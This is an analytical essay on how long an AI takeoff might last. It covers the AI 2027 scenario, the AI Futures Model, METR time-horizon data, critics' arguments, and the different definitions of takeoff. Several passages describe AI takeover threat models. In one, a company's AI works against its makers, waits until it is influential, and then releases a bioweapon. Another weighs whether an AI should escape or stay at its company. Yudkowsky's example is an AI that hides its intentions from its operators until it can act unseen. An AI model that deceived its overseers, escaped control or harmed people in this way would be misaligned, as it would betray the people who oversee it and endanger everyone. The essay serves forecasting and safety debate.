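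The 19 years for the second gap come from a short piece of arithmetic. The authors assumed that the field would have accumulated ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matched the company's median researcher. Reaching the level of a superhuman researcher would take another five, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice:

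15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the total would have to double twice, from 20 to 80, and the gap would be 60 years. With the same multipliers, closing that gap would take about eleven months instead of three and a half. Doubling one guess therefore adds more than half a year to the takeoff.

Assuming the superhuman coder came in March 2027, the authors gave an 80% chance that superintelligence would arrive between June 2027 and some date after 2100. Even that range leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which the simulation treats as known. It also leaves out growth in computing power, which would shorten the takeoff.

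Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch gave medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the second. Those figures suggest a takeoff at least twice as long as the authors' median for the same stretch, but still intermediate in speed.

The forecast takeoff happens inside a data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that this avoids most of the delays of building factories or satisfying regulators. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes the scenario as unusually detailed but calls for more detail on the activities that make up AI research. That criticism is reasonable because the later multipliers depend on AI choosing experiments far better than any person can, and nobody knows how much better it would be.

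### From superintelligence to defeat

The story splits into two endings in late 2027, when OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is working against it. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors considered more likely, the committee votes to continue, and superintelligence arrives in December.

In the scenario, industrial growth speeds up in 2028. The AIs first direct people to build robots and factories, and the robots then build more of both. The United States and China set aside special zones where this construction is exempt from the usual restrictions. In 2030 the AIs release a biological weapon that kills almost everyone.

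Filan asked why such a capable AI would wait two years. Lifland answered that it loses almost nothing by waiting. By the end of 2027 it is making the company's important decisions and advising the government, so people are very unlikely to take back control. But it still depends on people to run power stations and chip factories. The AIs in the story attack only when they are extremely confident that their own industry can survive without human workers. Lifland added that the authors did not feel strongly about the exact date.

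Kokotajlo's earlier distinction between the point of no return and the visible takeover explains these dates. Lifland placed the point of no return in late 2027, several months after the superhuman coder arrives and before the industrial boom begins. In this scenario, life would seem good during the rapid growth of 2028 and 2029, but that growth would come too late to serve as a warning because people could no longer change the outcome.

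The wait also depends on the AI staying at its company. Lifland thought an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the systems still there, and might alert people to the danger. An AI that stays has the company's computers and growing influence over the government. He agreed that the case for staying would be less clear if several companies had equally good AI, since the story simplifies by following only one American company.

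In the other ending, the committee slows development by a few months, and OpenBrain uses the time to switch to a safer design. Lifland said the authors tried to write a version in which people had much more time, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. With China only months behind, they thought even a successful pause would be uncomfortably short.

### METR's time horizons and the start date

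The calendar dates in AI 2027 depend on the takeoff starting in 2027, but the durations don't. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had an 80% time horizon of fifteen minutes, so it completed about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person fifteen minutes.

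METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and every 3.5 months from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months for the 80% horizon. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years.

They also thought that doublings might get shorter. A person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so long tasks may demand few new skills. They gave this possibility a probability of 40–45%, and in that case made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Counting from March 2025, with 2,000 hours in a working year, these assumptions give very different dates:

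| Horizon needed | Doublings needed | All doublings take 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | 16 | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |

These dates leave out the model's other adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added time for AI to become cheaper and faster, and subtracted time because AI would help with research and because companies have better models than they release. With those adjustments, the median from this method was 2027 for both of them.

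Later measurements roughly support the assumed pace. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

By then METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. It estimated that the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider that figure robust.

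This limit is well below the range that matters for AI 2027. Even Jurkovic's requirement, about 250 hours, is four doublings above 16 hours, and Lifland's is ten. Both also require an 80% success rate, which is harder to reach than 50%. METR's tasks therefore can't be used to tell whether doublings are getting shorter in that range.

Lifland told Filan that the task suite was basically saturated and might or might not be extended. He had hoped to rely more on measurements of how much AI speeds up people's work, but METR was having trouble with those too. Filan had just explained that hardly anyone is willing to work without AI for the comparison.

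### How the dates have held up

In AI 2027, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026. Anthropic found that its own pace had not doubled in a sustained way by August, which is compatible with that figure but also with a much smaller effect. The scenario's central claim, that superintelligence follows about a year after the superhuman coder, can't be checked until such a coder exists.

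The authors themselves mainly criticized the start date. They had overestimated how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a correction saying that an error in the code for one of the models had moved its median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did.

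That change mainly affects when the takeoff begins. If the same year-long takeoff began in 2031, people would have four more years to prepare but no more time to respond once it started.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends using policy to lengthen the transition. Lifland had told Filan that the group planned its next scenario partly as a prescription. AI 2027 was meant to predict what governments would do, while in the new scenario the US government acts as the authors hope it will. Lifland expected the scenario to have AGI arrive in roughly 2030 by default and to set out detailed rules for international coordination.

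In AI 2027, the speed of takeoff follows mostly from the technology and the race with China, and people manage at most a pause of a few months. In the new scenario, governments choose a slower pace together. Lifland said that "we barely got by" in the better ending of AI 2027, whereas the new scenario was meant to describe what would give a very high chance of success.

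## Probability estimates for the length of takeoff

*AI 2027* (2025) told a single story, and many readers took the year in its title as a firm prediction. That November, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The forecasts behind the story did give ranges, but separate ones for the arrival of the superhuman coder and for the takeoff that followed.

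In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. It runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, so it gives a probability for each length of takeoff.

### Research taste

The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until a company has an automated coder. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends when AI matches the company's best researcher and can do all AI research. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers until it is superintelligent or reaches the limits of intelligence.

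Takeoff covers the second and third stages. It starts from the automated coder, which is an easier milestone than AI 2027's superhuman coder because it only has to replace a company's coders, not far outdo them.

Lifland expects research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, to matter more than coding in a very fast takeoff. He told Filan that unlimited coding labour might speed up research only about fifteenfold, because the company would still have limited computing power for experiments and would be no better at choosing which ones to run. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so if taste becomes five times as good, the same chips yield five times as much research.

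He describes the feedback with two numbers. M is how many factors of ten AI's research effort gains, through better taste, when software becomes ten times as efficient. β is how many factors of ten the total stock of past research has to grow to make software ten times as efficient. M/β replaces r in Eth and Davidson's formula, so each doubling of research effort takes 2^(β/M − 1) times as long as the last. With the model's median inputs, β is about 1.27 times M, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

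The uncertainty is large. In 38% of the new model's runs, better research taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

M is also hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project asked people in the field how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones, then looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other activities. Lifland told Filan that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI's research taste improves. By August 2026, preliminary tests by P-Zero Research had provided some evidence, with Claude Opus 5 matching human experts on research questions that have checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimated rate of improvement in taste by about 10%.

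### Why the results are less binary

AI 2027's takeoff model held computing power fixed, which pushes results towards the extremes. Superintelligence follows within months if doublings get faster, but it can take decades if they get slower.

For example, suppose that each doubling of research speed takes 50% longer than the last and that the first takes four months. On fixed hardware, ten doublings take 38 years. Now suppose that new chips alone would double research speed every year. Each doubling then takes at most a year, and all ten take less than nine years.

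The AI Futures Model includes a growing supply of chips, so fewer of its runs stall for decades. It also gives a lower probability to very fast takeoffs, mainly because of the more cautious estimate of research taste. The AI Futures Project calls the combined result less "binary" than before. The project thinks the model still gives too low a probability to takeoffs of under ten years, because AI in the simulation doesn't help design or manufacture chips.

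### Lifland's estimates

In December 2025 Lifland gave both the model's results with his inputs and his own view after considering what the model leaves out. These are the chances for the time from automated coder to superintelligence:

| Length of takeoff | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years | 57% | 40% |

His adjustments add most to the middle row. He reasoned that AI would eventually speed up chip production and the rest of the economy, too slowly to have much effect within months but possibly within three years. Companies with abundant AI labour might also move to research that needs fewer experiments. These considerations are sensible, but they mean that nearly half of his probability for one to three years comes from judgement rather than the simulation.

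In Filan's interview, published in August 2026, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten, "or maybe a bit more". He still expected the automated coder in about 2032, so he evidently spoke before he revised that date in April. Combined with the table's 40% for takeoffs longer than three years, his answer implies about 20% for three to ten years and about 20% for more than a decade.

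Readers can't work out these lengths by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland's medians in the interview were 2032 for the automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, four years apart, although his median takeoff lasted two. To see how this can happen, take three equally likely cases:

| Automated coder | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7 years | 2035 |
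| 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |
| 2040 | 1 year | 2041 |

The median dates are 2032 and 2035, but the median takeoff lasts one year.

Kokotajlo's view of takeoff was similar to Lifland's, and he also shifted some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. He considered the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff than on dates.

Kokotajlo also questioned the model's result that early takeoffs tend to be fast. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in AI 2027, about twice the share among all runs. Kokotajlo thought late takeoffs might be faster instead. If the automated coder comes late, companies will have far more chips, and the first methods that work may use them so wastefully that there is a lot of room for quick improvement.

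### Errors about dates and errors about length

The best-known criticism of AI 2027's forecasts is about when takeoff starts. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, which extrapolated METR's time horizons to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Among other things, titotal criticized the assumption that each doubling of the horizon might take 10% less time than the last.

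The problem is easy to reproduce. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting length. If AI's horizon in March 2025 had been fifteen seconds instead of fifteen minutes, it would have needed about six more doublings to reach the ten years of work that Lifland required, but they would have delayed the superhuman coder by only four months. The forecast therefore depends little on the data on what AI can do.

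Lifland told Filan that titotal had made some good points and that the team had changed the model in response. He credited another reader, Peter Johnson, with finding problems earlier. But he still expects the trend to bend upwards. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so a curve that leads to such an AI has to reach infinity at some point. He conceded that the date depends heavily on intuition, and saw no way to avoid this until forecasters agree on a trend and how to extend it.

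Titotal also objected to people making important decisions on the basis of such models. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to consider whether their career will last long enough to earn back the large upfront cost. This is a fair defence of forecasting in general, but it gives no reason to trust a particular curve.

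The critique does not affect AI 2027's estimate of a one-year takeoff, which came from a separate calculation that starts once the superhuman coder exists. The AI Futures Model changed both the estimated arrival date of the superhuman coder and the estimated length of takeoff, for largely different reasons.

With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay came from correcting the old model's overestimate of how much early AI would help with research. The other three came in roughly equal parts from revised inputs (mostly about time horizons), slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. The forecast takeoff became longer mainly because of the new estimate of research taste.

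### How the estimates moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo (2026) gives a fuller account, in which Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than either had assumed, and Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. They therefore expected takeoff to begin sooner, but apparently not to be much shorter.

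In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was doubling coders' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speedup. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The two new methods and the existing one gave similar dates.

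The same update changed the takeoff part of the model so that a company in the simulation has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The AI Futures Project also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which some of its earlier estimates had left ambiguous. The probabilities therefore describe how long takeoff would last if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

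Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, adjusted the simulated takeoffs directly. He measured takeoff from the automated coder to AI that matches top experts, so his takeoffs end before superintelligence. To allow for AI's help with chip production, he gave each run a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability, so at least a quarter of the runs have to finish within two years. To allow for delays the model may have missed, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Both changes move probability towards takeoffs of months to years.

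The AI Futures Project also checks AI 2027 against events, and in August it put the real pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. An earlier estimate of 65% had led to an argument on Second Thoughts, where a critic pointed out that the figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's help with research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Someone noted in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Help with research is the more relevant measure for the length of takeoff, because the feedback loop depends on it.

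Evidence about that loop came in November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judging by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

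Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project wrote in the title of another update that it "looks like" the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 after all. Cotra, who now works at METR, said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expected much faster gains in capability within a year or two, as AI automates AI research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was possible but less than 50% likely, and worried that some people were overreacting.

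METR's finding supports the view that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it is weaker evidence about the length of takeoff. At double the old pace, ten years' worth of progress would still take five years, so a forecast of a one-year takeoff depends on the speedup continuing to grow. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff over the following year and thought arguments about how to model it would matter more. METR's report is more evidence than he expected, but estimating the length of takeoff from it still requires a model.

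### Takeoffs of weeks or less

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't forecast how long takeoff will last, though people still associate Yudkowsky with the shortest takeoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims nobody intended and would kill everyone. They treat this outcome as easier to predict than its date or the path to it. In their illustrative story, an AI escapes from its company and gathers resources for some time before it becomes superintelligent. The book therefore makes a much weaker claim about the length of takeoff than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" of 2008.

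Speed still affects one of their main arguments, which is that people can test safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. The methods could fail in a two-year takeoff as well as a two-week one if the stronger AI differs from its predecessors in some way that matters. But a longer takeoff would probably give researchers more systems of intermediate strength to learn from, and more time to study them.

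The AI Futures Model is poor evidence against a takeoff of days. Under its formula for taste, each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before, however quickly taste improves. Even at that limit, an endless series of doublings takes twice as long as the first one. If the first takes two months, the whole series takes four. A sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky described in 2008 would need a mechanism that the simulation lacks, such as a single discovery that transforms the AI.

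### Takeoffs of decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each step has its own delays. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, for example, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

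Most of this is compatible with a takeoff of a year or two, as the AI Futures Project defines it. All three stages of its model take place inside a company eager to use its own AI, and the milestones measure what AI can do, whether or not anyone else has adopted it.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims does conflict with the model. They argue that AI often has to learn from real-world use, where experience accumulates slowly and errors can have serious consequences, so slow adoption also holds back capability. Like Reed's objection about the supply of real problems, this argument has less force for AI research, where a company can run experiments on its own computers. The AI Futures Project published a reply, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology", in July 2025.

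Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, also expect a long wait, but they accept that AI could eventually make the economy grow explosively. In a 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they said the automation of all remote work was decades away. They doubted that AI could reach that point quickly through software research alone, since past advances had depended on both ideas and enormous increases in computing power. They thought rapid growth would come from automating many kinds of work across the economy, including the production of chips and energy. Their view is closer to Hanson's than to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

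If each major advance in AI needs more chips and a larger economy, takeoff will come later and last longer. The AI Futures Model partly accounts for this, since its experiments need computing power and chips arrive at a limited rate. It still gives a 26% chance of a takeoff under a year, because better research taste can make up for a shortage of experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is a reason to doubt that taste can make up for the shortage for long, and nobody has yet tested this with AI better than the best human researchers.

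Data from inside companies give the slower view some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at AI's performance on real research tasks at OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 had implied. METR's finding at Anthropic relied on well-specified tests, which Naam argues leave out much of the messiness of real work. If he is right, AI may keep improving quickly on tests while its contribution to research grows more slowly, and takeoff would last longer than the test scores suggest.

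## One trajectory classified under each definition

Forecasters who disagree about takeoff often also define it differently, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree about the future. Applying all the definitions to a single invented trajectory helps. The trajectory below is not a forecast, and its round numbers are only there to make the definitions easy to compare.

| Year | Growth of world output | Output at the end of the year (100 at the start of year 1) | What AI can do from the start of the year |
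|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | – |
| 2 | 4% | 107 | – |
| 3 | 6% | 114 | – |
| 4 | 10% | 125 | 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 5 | 20% | 150 | – |
| 6 | 40% | 210 | All coding at a leading company (automated coder) |
| 7 | 100% | 420 | 100% of cognitive tasks |
| 8 | – | – | Superintelligence |

Suppose also that output grows evenly within each year, that it grew by 3% a year before year 1, and that AI improves fairly steadily between milestones. AI counts as reaching human level at the start of year 7.

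| Definition | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's foom | Human level, year 7 | Superintelligence, year 8 | One year, so not foom |
| Bostrom's moderate takeoff | Human level, year 7 | Superintelligence, year 8 | One year, so moderate |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, year 6 | Superintelligence, year 8 | Two years |
| Davidson | 20% of tasks, year 4 | 100% of tasks, year 7 | Three years |
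| Christiano's slow takeoff | None; compares growth over four years and one year | None | Fast |

The lengths of one, two and three years are consistent because they cover different parts of the same history. The time from the start of Davidson's takeoff to the arrival of superintelligence is four years.

Bostrom's moderate category is wide enough to fit this trajectory even if the start date is somewhat uncertain. He dates the start of takeoff from a machine that matches an ordinary adult, which would probably arrive before one that can do everybody's work. If it arrived at the start of year 5, the takeoff would last three years and still be moderate. In LessWrong's early wiki entry, though, months counted as hard and years as soft, so a one-year takeoff falls on the border. It would count as fast in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

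Whether this trajectory counts as a foom depends on the assumption that AI improves steadily. If AI stayed near human level until the last fortnight of year 7 and then improved very rapidly, every date in the table would be the same, but Yudkowsky could fairly call it a foom. His 2008 scenario also had one system pulling far ahead of everyone else, and the trajectory doesn't specify how many companies are in the lead.

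Kokotajlo's alternative definition is based on conditions before the point of no return, so applying it requires a date for the loss of control. If people lost control halfway through year 6, they would have had a full year of 20% growth as a warning. If they lost it halfway through year 4, growth in the last full year would have been 6%, which many governments would have welcomed as a boom.

### Just short of a slow takeoff

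For Christiano, the question is whether output doubles over four complete years before the first one-year doubling begins. That doubling takes place in year 7, and the fastest four years before it are years 3 to 6:

1.06 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.40 = 1.96

Output therefore falls just short of doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. If growth in year 6 were 45% instead of 40%, output would grow by a factor of 2.03 and the takeoff would count as slow. AI would reach every milestone on the same day in both versions, and output at the end of year 6 would differ by less than 4%.

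In the original version, the economy completes a four-year doubling about twelve days into year 7. That is too late for the takeoff to count as slow, because the one-year doubling has already begun. The takeoff would count as slow if the four-year doubling only had to finish before the one-year doubling finished.

Slightly slower growth can also turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. Suppose output grows by 99% instead of 100% in year 7, then more than doubles in year 8. In annual statistics, the first one-year doubling is now year 8. Output has already grown about 3.7-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

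The result is clearer on Christiano's companion test, which counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. In the invented trajectory, output first doubles over two calendar years in years 6 and 7. It grows by only about 64% over the eight years before that, whichever figure one uses for year 6. The version with 45% growth is therefore slow on the four-year test but clearly fast on the eight-year one.

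Statisticians would struggle to settle a case this close. Prices and products would be changing very quickly, and an error of about 0.6 percentage points a year over years 3 to 6 could reverse the result. Statisticians also couldn't publish the figure for year 7 until year 8, when superintelligence would already exist. One LessWrong reader suspected that a classic fast takeoff would never appear in GDP, because the measure would be obsolete before anyone collected the data.

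The test works much better when the cases differ widely. Four years of 5% growth raise output by 22%, while four years of 30% growth nearly triple it. Christiano and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about scenarios that differ by at least that much.

### Expecting years and still counting as "fast"

A person could expect this trajectory, with four years between AI that does a fifth of cognitive work and superintelligence, and still count as expecting a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo is close to that position. His view of takeoff length resembles that of Lifland, whose median time from automated coder to superintelligence is two years, as in the table. When an online commentator said the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, Kokotajlo answered that he still expected a fast one, because he thought superintelligence was too close for weaker AI to double the economy first.

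Another reader used the stock market value of the chipmaker Nvidia as a very loose measure of the wealth AI was adding, and thought the outcome was close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The reader judged that takeoff would be slow if Nvidia's value kept doubling or tripling each year, and fast if it quadrupled. The reader admitted that this was the wrong measure, but the result resembles Christiano's model of AI output, in which the boundary is also close to tripling.

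Christiano, the best-known proponent of slow takeoff, also thinks it could be very short. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that going from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world would more likely take years than decades, with "a real chance that it's months". He also thought that less than a year might pass between AI only helping with research and AI controlling everything, including killer robots. He and Kokotajlo could expect transitions of the same length and still be on what people usually describe as opposite sides of the debate.

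This happens because Christiano's test measures AI's effect on the economy, while the definitions that give lengths in years measure what AI can do. Davidson calls these "impact takeoff" and "capabilities takeoff". If firms adopt advanced AI faster than they adopted earlier versions, the impact takeoff is shorter. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until an AGI takes power by force, so the impact comes all at once even if the capabilities took years to develop.

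In the invented trajectory, AI improves fairly steadily, but most of the economic change comes late. Output rises by half in the first five years and almost triples in the next two.

The label can affect what people decide to do. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on perfecting every technical detail in advance. Anyone who applied this advice using the label would change plans if growth in year 6 were 45% instead of 40%. Governments have the same amount of time in both versions, so people should apply the advice using the dates instead.

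### Disputes over the words

Scott Alexander called forecasts like Davidson's "slow takeoff" but later treated that label as a mistake. He compared such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it but skiing down would still be terrifying.

The LessWrong user Raemon objected more angrily in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time, but came to suspect that it would take less, because in a smooth takeoff AI helps develop better AI all along. Raemon feared that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that advanced AI was far off.

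Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". Raemon would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubted that people would keep using words with so many syllables.

A reader objected that smoothness was not the main concern, since a smooth takeoff can be very short. Suppose the first AI able to transform the world takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10^34. Developers might close that gap in only a year by enlarging their training runs, without any jump. The reader preferred the terms "long duration" and "short duration". Raemon suggested shortening these to "long" and "short" takeoff, which another participant thought too easy to confuse with long and short timelines.

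People also disagree about whether a takeoff lasting months is slow or fast. *COT Scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* is a post about AI that improves its answers by reasoning for longer. Its author called a rise from subhuman to superhuman ability slow if it took months or years, and fast if it took hours or days. When asked to drop the word "slow", the author declined to abandon the language everyone else was using. Another participant in the same discussion said that self-improvement lasting months would count as "sharp takeoff" for most purposes. If superintelligence arrived a month early in the invented trajectory, the final eleven months would be slow by the author's definition and sharp by the other participant's.

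Someone else suggested naming the unit, as in "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff. This seems the best of the proposals, as long as speakers also give the start and end points. "One year from human level" and "three years from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them" both describe the trajectory accurately, without any need to argue about what "slow" means.

### Whether smooth progress so far counts

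A related dispute concerns what recent history shows. One LessWrong reader wrote that slow takeoff had largely won the debate, since AI had improved fairly steadily. Another replied that the debate had never been about this, because people who predicted a sudden acceleration expected it only once AI could do AI research. The second reader was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been, but was willing to bet against Christiano's forecast for world output because developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value.

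Yudkowsky's own statements support much of this reply. In 2008 he placed "the real FOOM" at the point where an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicted that people would be able to look back and find forerunners of any fast takeoff. He gave the example of an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators and does nothing suspicious because they might still catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything goes ahead, so a small rise in ability completely changes the behaviour. Smooth growth through year 6 of the invented trajectory would not rule out such a change.

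This defence leaves Yudkowsky's view compatible with almost any record of progress before takeoff, because it sets no lower threshold for when takeoff could begin. Christiano said in another part of Yudkowsky and Christiano that AI would gradually get faster at tasks and produce better work. Yudkowsky answered that his knowledge was about a "sufficiently high level". He was confident that takeoff would follow once AI was well above the mathematician John von Neumann, but less sure how far below that level it might begin.

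Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives the best reply to the claim that earlier progress is irrelevant. It argues that AI "smart enough to improve itself" is "not a crucial threshold", because AI will do research much as people do and gradually get better at it. If Christiano is right, no clear date separates relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence. In the invented trajectory, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks two years before the automated coder arrives. If it is already helping with AI research by then, the pace of progress in years 4 and 5 is direct evidence about the feedback loop.

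Christiano added that AI able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up AI safety research. He conceded that this doesn't solve the problem, but thought it undermined the claim that self-improvement quickly puts people in a situation they can't survive.

The 2026 findings from Anthropic and METR have strengthened his reply, because they look more like improvement by degrees than a threshold.

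Gradual automation can still have most of its effect near the end. By Davidson's lower bound, research output is only about a third higher when AI does a quarter of the tasks, but ten times as high at 90% and twenty times at 95%. Smooth progress while AI does a quarter of the work is therefore relevant to the debate, but it is weak evidence about how fast progress will be when AI does nearly all of it.
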